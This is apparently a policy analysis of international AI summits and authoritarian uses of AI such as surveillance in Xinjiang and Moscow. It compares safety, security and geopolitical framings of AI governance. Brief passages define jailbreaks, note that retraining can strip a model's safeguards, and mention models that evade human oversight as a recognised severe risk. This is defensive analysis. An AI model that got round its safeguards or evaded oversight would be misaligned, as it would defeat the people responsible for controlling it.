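# AI Summits and Authoritarian Uses of AI: Safety and Security Framings of AI Governance Compared

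## The AI summits, authoritarian uses of AI and the terms of the debate

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have each hosted one since, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027. The summits initially focused on the dangers of the most advanced AI models. Authoritarian governments, including China's and Russia's, use AI for surveillance, propaganda and weapons, and critics doubt that the summits do much about it.

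The dispute became public at the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the leaders of ten countries had agreed on principles for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, had promised to publish plans for measuring and reducing the risks of their models. These promises were all voluntary. Russia did not attend. The hosts had invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. China attended but declined to sign the ministers' statement, The Independent reported.

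Geoffrey Cain, policy director of the Tech Integrity Project and author of a book on Chinese surveillance, told The Washington Times that a key struggle between democracies and authoritarian governments is over "who will control the latest cutting-edge AI, and how they will use it". He said voluntary pledges from companies would not solve a problem of that size.

Later events partly support Cain on the pledges. After the 2026 summit, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* noted that several companies had still not published the plans they promised in Seoul. But his point about control would hold even if every company had complied, because a police ministry that builds its own surveillance system has made no pledge. The governments' promises had a similar gap. In the ministerial statement, reproduced in the Australian Department of Industry's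 *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the examples of severe risk were models that help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. Neither example covers a government that uses AI against its own citizens. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, did raise the subject in Seoul, warning the summit by video about mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons.

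### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) traces the summits' change of direction through their titles, from "safety" to "action" to "impact".

- Bletchley Park, November 2023 (AI Safety Summit): the British government deliberately confined the meeting to the safety of the most advanced models, as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains.
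- Seoul, May 2024 (AI Seoul Summit): South Korea and Britain kept safety on the agenda and added innovation and inclusivity.
- Paris, February 2025 (AI Action Summit): spending plans and rollout targets filled the main stage, by the account in CEPA's *AI Summitry*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis.
- New Delhi, February 2026 (AI Impact Summit): India wanted "demonstrable impact", with inclusive growth as the main aim.
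- Geneva, 21 and 22 June 2027 (Geneva AI Summit): the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Attendance also grew, from about 100 at Bletchley Park to more than 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi, according to Alanoca and Okolo. New Delhi was the first summit that people could attend without an invitation. More governments endorsed the results, too. Russia, absent from Seoul, endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside China and the United States. CEPA attributes this broad support to the declaration's wording, which creates no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability, so governments give up very little by endorsing it.

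Authoritarian uses of AI may get more attention at the Geneva summit, though nothing yet guarantees it. In July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti announced the summit's dates at a United Nations meeting on AI governance. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that he also spoke there for some forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chairs this year, and named arbitrary surveillance and disinformation among the threats that governments must recognise. The summit's official priorities of prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" are more general.

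### Four kinds of authoritarian use

Authoritarian exploitation of AI occurs when a government that is not accountable to voters uses AI to repress people at home, manipulate or attack people abroad through influence and cyber operations, or gain military advantage. In practice, the term also covers the export of surveillance tools.

Repression at home is the most familiar authoritarian use of AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how officials in the Chinese region of Xinjiang combine biometric, medical, location and communications data on the Uyghur minority in one policing system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In Moscow, the authorities introduced Sfera, a face-recognition payment system for the metro, as a convenience for passengers. By 2022, police had used it to find and detain 141 residents over protests. Police also arrested some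 past protesters shortly before major holidays, when nobody had yet planned a demonstration.

Operations abroad include disinformation, hacking and what researchers call transnational repression, in which a government pursues its critics after they have left the country. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described cases in a threat report of September 2026. According to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, state-linked organisations, state contractors and spyware vendors had used Claude to build and run surveillance, and some were targeting exiled dissidents. Anthropic found and disrupted these operations between January and July 2026. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) calls on AI companies to help curb such misuse.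 Every case it discusses comes from Anthropic's report, so the public evidence is limited to what one company detected and chose to publish. Software agents may also make blame harder to assign. Tech Policy Press' *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* points out that a government could claim an agent had acted on its own or been manipulated by someone else.

Exports spread the problem to governments that could not build such systems themselves. In a Carnegie Endowment (2019) commentary, a researcher who had studied 90 countries, from closed autocracies to flawed democracies, reported that Chinese companies were exporting AI surveillance. By October 2026, Dergacheva (2026), in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance*, was describing a trade backed by several authoritarian states. Exports fit the definition less neatly than the other uses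 because the buyer, which may be an elected government, decides how to use the equipment.

Military uses of AI range from choosing targets to steering drones and missiles. Governments discuss them mainly at a separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul in September 2024, after the AI summit held there in May. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported that China opted out of the summit's final document and that the organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

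### Democracies use the same tools

Elected governments also use AI to watch people and fight wars. Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared, only Xinjiang's platform and Moscow's Sfera belong to autocracies. The other four are number-plate cameras that the private company Flock Safety supplies in more than 6,000 American cities, face-recognition vans that 13 British police forces use, an Amsterdam program for detecting welfare fraud, and Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Some of the worst failures of oversight were among these four. The Israeli military said that analysts checked Lavender's targets against international law. Investigative reports found that the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, confirming only that it was male, although the system had an error rate of 10 per cent. American police must record a reason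 for each search of the number-plate data, but many entered reasons too vague to audit.

The political scientist Marlies Glasius defined authoritarian practices in terms of accountability before the current generation of AI existed. *Taking off the blinkers* (Glasius, 2018) defines an authoritarian practice as an organised pattern of "sabotaging accountability to people over whom a political actor exerts control", by cutting off their access to information or disabling their voice. An elected government can do this too. *Illiberal and Authoritarian Practices in the Digital Sphere* (Glasius, 2018) uses the US National Security Agency's secret mass collection of data as an illustration. It classes a practice as illiberal if it harms a person's autonomy and dignity, and as authoritarian if it damages accountability.

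Whether a face-recognition camera is authoritarian depends on whether the people it watches can find out about it, object, and remove the officials responsible. Amsterdam's welfare program is an example of such accountability. Tests found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others, and the city shut it down after a series of bias audits. It is the only one of the six systems that officials have formally dismantled. Lavender may also be out of use, but nobody has confirmed it. The other four are expanding, in both democracies and autocracies.

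Sania and colleagues conclude that regime type does not fully explain where dangerous features turn up. Their evidence supports this conclusion, but it cannot show that the danger is equal everywhere, because they looked for features that enable repression and left the study of features that limit it to later work. They also set aside differences of scale and purpose, which are very large between a municipal welfare check and mass detention in Xinjiang.

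Broader figures suggest the same thing but have a similar weakness. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) reports that the average digital repression score across the world's countries rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in the United States, Argentina and Italy as well as in China and Russia. Feldstein and Joshi consider AI a big factor because it lets security services sift messages, bank records and location data faster and at falling cost. But the scores also cover internet shutdowns and censorship, and they do not isolate AI's contribution.

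The definition of authoritarian exploitation given above is narrower than Glasius's. It covers only governments that voters cannot hold to account, because those are the ones Cain and other critics want the summits to restrain. The line between these governments and others is not fixed. Glasius's examples of authoritarian practice in 2018 included Hungary's media law, under which a government-controlled board could impose ruinous fines on broadcasters. Feldstein and Joshi note that Hungarian voters have since removed the incumbent, partly because activists had exposed corruption through channels the state did not control.

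### Framings and terms

Governments approach AI in three main ways, and much of the argument about the summits is over which to adopt. A safety framing treats AI governance as preventing harm that AI systems may cause, intended or not, whoever builds or uses them. A security framing treats it as defence against adversaries who would attack, steal or misuse AI systems. A geopolitical framing treats it as part of a contest between states, mainly over who leads and who sets the rules. Cain's remark in Seoul fits mostly within the geopolitical framing, while the ministers he was criticising spoke mostly in terms of safety.

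Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change from year to year. The Bletchley Park summit focused on frontier AI, but much authoritarian use of AI does not involve it. Xinjiang's platform takes in data from sophisticated cameras, but investigators found that it used simple rules, with no machine-learning prediction, to select people for police to detain. Sania and colleagues therefore argue that AI-enabled repression is a present danger that does not depend on highly capable models. The Anthropic cases show that state-linked groups are also using frontier models, but even perfect control of those models would leave the older systems running.

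An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain and the United States announced the first two at Bletchley Park. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had said they would set up their own, and ten countries and the European Union had agreed to link these bodies in a network. CSIS counted this among Seoul's substantive results. The institutes give governments some technical knowledge of their own about what the models can do, but testing a model before its release does not show how a foreign police force will later use it.

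Every AI summit so far has produced a non-binding declaration, which governments endorse politically but which creates no legal duty and no penalty. These declarations are quick to negotiate, and governments that reject binding rules can still join them. The United States, for example, endorsed the New Delhi text while opposing formal global governance of AI, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A government that breaks its commitments risks embarrassment at most, which may matter little to a ruler who controls the press at home.

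### Two separate questions

Critics of the summits often conflate two questions: whether such meetings can restrain states such as China and Russia, and what changes when a government treats AI as a matter of security or rivalry instead of safety. Even if the summits fail to restrain China, a harder line might not succeed either. A government can also adopt a security framing for its own reasons, changing what its AI institute tests or which chips its companies may sell, without affecting how Moscow polices its metro.

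The summit texts record what governments promised, and reports on surveillance, influence operations and weapons show what they did afterwards. Neither shows what governments would have done without the summits. If a government endorses a declaration and its surveillance system keeps growing, this suggests that the summits restrained it weakly, but does not prove that they had no effect. Studies of official language can show that ministers changed the vocabulary they use to frame AI. Evidence of whether money, staff or law followed has to come from what happened to the AI institutes, export controls and national policies, where the effects of a new framing are hard to separate from those of a change of government or more capable models.

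## How safety, security and geopolitical framings differ

Officials who adopt different framings look for different dangers in the same AI system. Engineers in aviation, chemicals and nuclear power have long separated safety, which concerns accidents, from security, which concerns attacks, with different experts and rules for each. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI and compares the two approaches on four dimensions: what they protect, where they expect harm to come from, how they frame the problem, and how they assign responsibility.

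### Accidents and attackers

Safety work protects people and their surroundings from the AI system, while security work protects the system from people who want to break or exploit it. If a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, that is a safety failure. If an intruder corrupts a company's training data, that is a security problem even before the resulting model harms anyone.

These goals lead to different judgments of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Some critics consider jailbreaks unimportant because the bomb-making advice they extract is too naive to use. Qi and colleagues reply that, from a security standpoint, a broken safeguard is already a failure. The same weakness could matter far more in a more capable model.

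Safety researchers mostly study harm that nobody intended, while security researchers assume an adversary who keeps trying and adapts to each defence. For example, developers use human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests. This can be a useful safety measure but a weak security measure, because it reduces the harm ordinary users come across and does much less against someone determined to get round it. Some cases fall in between, such as people who provoke a chatbot into offensive replies for fun.

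Whether a problem is framed as one of safety or security has large practical effects. Safety engineers estimate how often things go wrong. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that occurs by accident once in a million requests. If users send a model ten million requests a day, they will hit the fault about ten times a day, and the developer can decide whether that is tolerable. But an attacker who knows which request triggers the fault can trigger it every time. Making the fault ten times rarer would prevent nine in ten of the accidents but would not hinder that attacker.

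A safety engineer chooses a model's parameters to minimise the expected harm from requests drawn from normal use, while a security engineer minimises the greatest harm an attacker can cause by choosing the request. These aims can conflict, because training a model on hostile inputs makes it harder to fool but can make it less accurate on ordinary ones. A low failure rate may be enough evidence for a safety engineer, but a single successful attack can discredit a security defence that has survived a thousand others.

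Responsibility follows a similar division. In aviation, safety rules cover maintenance and flight procedures, while security rules cover passenger screening and cockpit doors. Courts may also treat safety and security failures differently. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company could be liable if it released a model with no safeguards and it caused harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, the user's act might break the legal link between the company and the harm. Their suggestion is tentative because American law on AI liability is unsettled.

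*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attacks. Governments use both words more loosely. A safety framing usually includes deliberate misuse, as does the *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues cite as an example of the broad usage. Ministers who talk about security usually mean national security rather than the security of a model.

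The technical definitions also leave out much of what the summits' critics worry about. When the Moscow police use Sfera to find a protester, the system has not malfunctioned and nobody has attacked it. Better security, in the engineers' sense, would protect the system from activists who wanted to disable it.

### Nuclear safety and nuclear security

Nuclear power is the best-known case of governments negotiating separately on accidents and attacks. Two advisory groups to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) trace the history in a joint report. Until 1986, governments broadly regarded nuclear safety as a national responsibility. The Chernobyl accident that year spread radioactive material across borders, and within a year governments had adopted conventions on notifying and assisting one another. In the 1990s they added conventions on the safety of nuclear power plants and nuclear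 waste.

Work on nuclear security began because people feared that someone would steal highly enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb. A convention on protecting nuclear material entered into force in 1987. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments strengthened it and adopted a separate convention against nuclear terrorism. Unlike the safety treaties, the security treaties require states to make certain acts crimes.

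Secrecy helped to keep nuclear safety and nuclear security apart. A country can usually tell its neighbours how it prevents accidents without making itself more vulnerable, but describing its guards and locks would help a thief. According to the advisory groups, this need for confidentiality limited international contact on security. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, *Nuclear Security Post-Fukushima*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, noted that the security conventions as a result lacked the provisions for peer review and information sharing found in the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

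Planning for safety also differs from planning for security. For safety, a plant's operator works out a "design basis accident" that the plant must withstand without unacceptable releases of radiation, and a regulator reviews it. For security, the government defines a "design basis threat", which specifies the number of attackers to expect, their weapons and whether they would have inside help. An operator could not derive this from engineering data, because it depends on who might want to attack the country.

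Separating safety from security has drawbacks. Participants at a 2018 IAEA meeting noted that some public bodies have to release safety reports that may contain sensitive security information, according to the IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface*. The advisory groups want policymakers to consider safety and security together.

AI may be harder than nuclear technology to divide into safety and security tracks. Negotiating nuclear safety and security separately allowed governments to be open about reactor accidents while keeping their guard arrangements secret. With AI, a prompt that makes a model misbehave is both a fault the developer needs to repair and a method an attacker can use, so a government could not easily assign it to one track. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics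 of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it helps show which policies would not work for AI.

### One Chinese word for two ideas

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as does the Russian *bezopasnost*. English is one of the few languages that separate them, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). The word *anquan* alone therefore does not show whether a Chinese text is about accidents or attacks.

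The difference between safety and security has complicated diplomacy before. Qi and colleagues recall that American officials often found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques than security techniques, because sharing the latter could expose weaknesses in America's own systems. The officials therefore had to specify exactly what they were offering, especially in translation. Qi and colleagues expect similar trouble if the United States proposes an agreement on "AI safety" and means it to include security.

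In Chinese AI policy, *anquan* also covers the political security of the Communist Party's rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines a national standard for generative AI that applies from November 2025. The standard's Chinese title uses the word twice, once in "cybersecurity" and once in a phrase that can mean either "safety requirements" or "security requirements". Developers must guard against 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. One of the bodies involved in drafting the standard helped write sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

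Researchers disagree about how close Chinese and Western views have become. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge to test their models and keep them safe. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw a "strong similarity" between the pledge and international thinking on catastrophic risks. China Media Project is more doubtful, because ten of the 17 companies also contributed to the standard and so probably understand "safety" as its drafters do. It also asked three Chinese chatbots, from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. All three responses praised the government, and only Alibaba's named any programmes.

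Asking three chatbots a few questions cannot show how much weight Chinese companies give to catastrophic risks. A company could censor its model and also test whether the model helps people make biological weapons, so Singer may be right about the pledge even if China Media Project is right about the standard. But the standard does show that Chinese regulators count political censorship as part of *anquan*.

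A joint declaration on AI safety can therefore be read in two ways. A British official might take it as a promise to test for dangerous capabilities, while a Chinese official might count the censorship of chatbots as compliance. This ambiguity helps governments reach agreement but makes it harder to check whether they have kept it. The Chinese word for "safety" also appears in the Chinese name of Xi Jinping's Global Security Initiative. *Chinese-English Communication Risks* (Golden, 2024) discusses that name as part of a wider problem of terms whose connotations differ between languages. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua University, who have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, concluded that they needed parallel American and Chinese glossaries.

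### How officials turn an issue into a security matter

Copenhagen School scholars developed securitisation theory in the 1990s to explain how officials take an issue out of ordinary politics and treat it as a security matter. A danger does not become a security matter just because it is serious. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the theory to AI.

Securitisation starts when a speaker, usually a political leader or senior official whose position gives the claim weight, presents something as an existential threat, meaning a threat to the survival of the state or of something else that people value. An audience then has to accept the claim. The audience might be legislators who must approve the money, companies that must give up a supplier, or allied governments. If the audience accepts the claim, officials can take exceptional measures that they could not have justified under normal rules,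 such as a sudden ban or a secret programme. If it does not, the attempt to securitise the issue has failed.

Max gives the example of American efforts to convince European companies, governments and voters that relying on Chinese AI hardware is a security threat. Many of these Europeans have commercial reasons to keep the equipment, and some have had good experiences with Chinese technology, so Max is unsure whether they will be convinced. If they accepted the American claim, their governments could order companies to remove equipment that complied with all the ordinary rules.

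Securitisation theory does not settle whether a threat is real. Officials may exaggerate a small problem or fail to persuade anyone of a grave one. Not every security framing involves securitisation. For example, a cyber agency that routinely checks AI models for weaknesses is using its ordinary powers. But someone who warns that a runaway AI could wipe out humanity and calls for an emergency halt to development is trying to securitise the issue in the language of safety.

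China fits the theory less easily. Its leaders need less public consent for measures that would be exceptional in a democracy, so outside observers may struggle to tell who the audience is or whether it has accepted anything.

### When a rival's progress is the threat

Under a geopolitical framing, a rival's success is a threat even without attack, theft or misuse. Officials in Washington may see a Chinese model as a threat because it brings China level with the United States, even if the model never fails and no criminal misuses it. The Center for AI Policy describes American policymakers as worried about China "catching up". They care about the size of the gap, so they may oppose an advance that would benefit both countries if it would benefit China more.

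Qi and colleagues do not discuss the geopolitical framing, but their dimensions can be applied to it. In this framing, the country's lead needs protecting, and the danger comes from a rival's progress. Officials describe the problem by comparing countries, and responsibility shifts towards the trade, foreign and defence ministries.

Hatz reviews a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", which adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. Rival powers could attack one another's critical AI infrastructure, and this threat could deter any of them from trying to dominate the others through superintelligence. Under this proposal, a government would have reason to sabotage a foreign project that was about to succeed, even if nobody had misused it.

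Rivalry may also cause investment in safety to increase overall risk. Hatz describes a theoretical model by Stafford and colleagues in which such investment can have this effect because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The model also points to particular dangers when competitors are closely matched. It identifies a possible mechanism but cannot show how often safety investment increases risk in practice.

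Mistrust can affect how governments interpret accidents. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that a government may mistake a technical malfunction for a deliberate attack. Xiao also argues that excessive securitisation deepens mistrust, and viewing every AI advance as zero-sum makes cooperation on safety politically difficult when countries most need it.

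Chinese researchers have an interest in making this argument, because American restrictions affect Chinese companies. But something similar has happened to nuclear security, where both countries want to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. Ten years ago they opened a joint training and research centre near Beijing. NTI reports that strategic competition has since derailed their official work, although experts from both sides still met at the centre in July 2026.

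### One open-weight model under three framings

Suppose a Chinese company releases a capable open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and retrain it, and the company cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. A government outside China has to decide how to respond, and how it frames the issue affects almost every part of the decision.

| | Safety framing | Security framing | Geopolitical framing |
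|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How likely is the model to cause harm, and how serious would the harm be? | What could an adversary do with the model, or do to its users through it? | Does the release narrow our lead or make other countries depend on China? |
| Test | Failure rates on a broad sample of requests, including harmful ones | Attempts to remove the safeguards, find hidden behaviour and use the model for attacks | Comparison with the best domestic models, and estimates of foreign adoption and of the chips used in training |
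| Body in charge | AI institute or product regulator | AI institute with cyber and intelligence agencies | Trade, foreign and defence ministries |
| Partners | Any competent testers, including Chinese ones | Allies who can keep results secret | Allies and countries choosing between suppliers |
| Remedy | Publish the results, warn users and help the developer fix the next version | Keep the model off sensitive networks and strengthen likely targets | Tighten export controls and fund competing models |

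A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, it might refuse nearly every harmful request in normal use but lose its safeguards after a few hours of retraining. A safety tester who looked only at failure rates would be reassured, but a security tester would assume that attackers had already retrained their copies and would measure what the model could do without safeguards. A model with poor safeguards and mediocre abilities might worry both testers but interest the trade ministry little.

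The framings also disagree about whom to work with. From a safety perspective, Chinese specialists are valuable partners because they can reach the developer. Prominent figures in CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI institutes, include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They could pass a foreign warning to senior Chinese officials, but intelligence agencies might refuse to share any information with them because of those same connections.

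Officials could still share the results of one set of capability tests, since they all need to know what the model can do. They also all want to keep terrorists from using it to make a biological weapon. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* raises the possibility of an initial agreement between Washington and Beijing to screen synthetic DNA or establish safeguards for models. Screening looks especially promising because DNA suppliers can check orders no matter which model a customer used, and neither government has to reveal anything about its AI.

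Sharing safety research is much harder. The foreign testers might invent a technique that stops people from removing the model's safeguards. From a safety perspective, they should send it to the Chinese company before the next release, since the model has users all over the world. A security official would first want to know whether the technique revealed weaknesses in their own country's models. An official mainly concerned with rivalry would want to keep it secret in any case, because a more reliable Chinese model would win more customers.

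RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) looks for a compromise. It cites US cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, which help a government keep control of its nuclear weapons. The United States had an interest in its enemy's weapons being under firm control. RAND sees a similar interest in safer Chinese AI but warns against improving China's AI capabilities. It therefore suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting. The two governments could do that without much trust, but the technique in this example would not reach the Chinese company.

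Safety and security officials disagree less sharply about publishing flaws. Safety officials want users to know about a flaw, while security officials want to withhold the details until the likely targets have protected themselves. Delaying publication can satisfy both, as it often does with ordinary software, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to helping the Chinese developer at all.

Now suppose the police in Xinjiang use the model to sort reports on Uyghurs. A safety framing covers this harm in principle, but its usual remedies (warnings and technical fixes) work only if the user or the developer wants to prevent the harm. Under a security framing, the foreign government would probably act only if the police began to pursue people on its territory, such as exiled dissidents. Export controls, the main geopolitical remedy, might slow the police by limiting their supply of chips.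 But officials who adopted the controls to preserve a technological lead could relax them in a trade deal, even if the surveillance continued.

### Is the distinction only verbal?

A sceptic could argue that this comparison makes too much of labels. The Center for AI Policy took roughly this view when Britain renamed its AI institute in February 2025. It considered debates over names a waste of time as long as such bodies work on both misuse and technical faults. Nuclear regulation lends this view some support, since the IAEA's advisory groups note that Canada, Sweden, Britain and the United States each make one organisation responsible for both safety and security. An AI institute could likewise test for both misuse and technical faults under either name.

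Safety and security remain different tasks, as Lin and colleagues show with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and the receiver can repeat the calculation to see whether noise has changed anything. A checksum does not stop an attacker, who can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, and calling it a security measure would not change that. To detect deliberate changes, the sender needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key.

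Labels can also affect which tasks people remember to do. American makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. These rules show that people can follow a safety procedure and still overlook attackers. A National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on defending them against adversaries. Qi and colleagues also counted words in a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of which concerned attacks on AI, though word counts are crude evidence.

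A narrow focus on security neglects the risk that AI systems will fail by accident. The Center for AI Policy compares it to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. An institute that drops "safety" from its name can avoid this weakness by continuing to test for accidental failures. If it stops testing for them, or stops sharing its findings with Chinese researchers, its framing has changed in practice, regardless of how officials describe it.

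## Arguments for and against using summits to restrain authoritarian states

A non-binding declaration cannot force a government to do anything, so an AI summit can restrain China or Russia only indirectly. People who argue about the summits usually have an indirect route in mind but seldom spell it out. There are at least five such routes. A summit could damage the reputations of governments that abuse AI, establish shared scientific findings, obtain promises from companies, help democracies coordinate, or put rivals in contact with each other.

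### Five routes to restraint

Concern for reputation can restrain a government that cares what its critics think. The agreed text has to describe the unacceptable practice clearly enough for people to recognise a breach, and outsiders have to be able to detect one. If reputational pressure works, we should see other governments quote the text when they criticise offenders, and some offenders stop. Others may start to hide or deny what they used to do openly, which would show that they now wanted to avoid exposure but would not help the people under surveillance.

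Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher on AI governance, came close to using a norm in this way in 2023. Huang called China's use of computer vision for domestic surveillance "perhaps somewhat counter to the values that they sign up to" (Henshall, 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*). The criticism was mild, partly because Huang could appeal only to general values. A text that described unacceptable surveillance would have given critics something more specific to quote.

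Scientific findings can restrain a government that has underestimated a danger to itself, such as a model that escapes its operators' control. This requires good evidence and scientists whom rival governments trust. If it works, governments that disagree about most things should cite the same findings and then change their own tests or rules. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 discussion whose participants saw different forums converging on similar risks, partly because of the International AI Safety Report and the first report of a 40-member UN scientific panel. But Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, so the two are not fully independent. A shared list of risks is also much weaker evidence of restraint than a change in what governments do.

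Scientific evidence is less likely to restrain repression, because a police ministry that tracks dissidents already knows what its system does. Researchers can still document the harm. The UN panel's seven subject areas include human rights and democracy, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. This may keep rival governments involved, but others will have to draw conclusions about particular countries.

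Promises from companies are the summits' most distinctive product. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, credit the summits with strengthening AI companies' safety teams and producing commitments that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's main authors, led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit, so he knows the subject well but has a stake in the summit's success.

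A company's summit promise can restrain a state only if outsiders can check whether the company is keeping it and the company is free to turn down its own government. Few companies in authoritarian states have that freedom. If the promises work, companies can be expected to refuse contracts, close accounts and report misuse by governments. Anthropic did some of this when it disrupted state-linked surveillance operations in 2026, though it could have done so without any summit.

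Democracies could also use a summit to coordinate among themselves. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argued around the time of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI that like-minded countries were regulating AI in different ways and needed common rules based on democratic principles. These countries together control chips, cloud services and large markets. To use this leverage consistently, they would have to agree on which uses are abusive and accept the same limits on their own police. The institute warned that more powerful AI would tempt democracies into mass monitoring too. If coordination works, these countries will probably adopt matching export rules for surveillance equipment, making it harder for abusive governments to buy. Planning this would be awkward at a summit that China attends, although ministers could meet separately while they are there.

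Direct contact between rivals can prevent misunderstandings and accidents. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends limiting US-China talks to shared technical problems, such as cyber threats and unreliable systems, and leaving out export controls. It also recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, citing a 2024 meeting in Geneva that stalled. If contact works, the two sides should keep talking during a crisis and warn each other about dangerous incidents.

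In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold such a dialogue and set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), which quotes Reuters. They agreed to this bilaterally, so rivals can talk without an AI summit. The agenda that MacCarthy and Schonander propose also leaves out how either government treats its own citizens. Only two of the five routes, reputation and coordination among democracies, bear directly on repression at home.

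### The case for including China

Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the Bletchley Park summit "a major diplomatic achievement", partly because Britain had persuaded China to sign alongside the United States, the EU and large developing countries. He thought the relationships formed at the summit were arguably as important as the commitments. Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, whose staff had helped Britain with parts of the summit.

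The main reason to invite China is that it develops advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Petropoulos, in *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless*, argued that shutting China out would make the British public less safe. This argument has grown stronger since 2023, when Baidu's chatbot sometimes performed worse than ChatGPT even in Chinese. Cheap Chinese open-weight models have since spread around the world, so a model safety agreement without their developers would miss a large part of the problem. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, adds that AI safety was one of the few subjects on which Britain and China could still cooperate.

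Cuéllar does not discuss what Britain or its allies gave up for China's signature, but the critics did. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) recounts that Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss, urged him to reconsider the invitation and stressed working with allies. Air Street Press, an investment firm's blog, argued that democracies had little to gain from involving a hostile government that had subverted other international institutions. It added that democracies had yet to agree among themselves on many of the issues. This second point is as much about timing as about China, since democracies could settle a common position first and invite China afterwards.

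Bill Drexel, then at the Center for a New American Security, doubted that China would cooperate even on narrow issues. He told Henshall that American diplomats had tried to separate common problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks from the wider rivalry. They thought China kept putting its manoeuvring against the United States ahead of these problems. Drexel also suggested that joining AI safety discussions might simply buy China time to develop its own AI.

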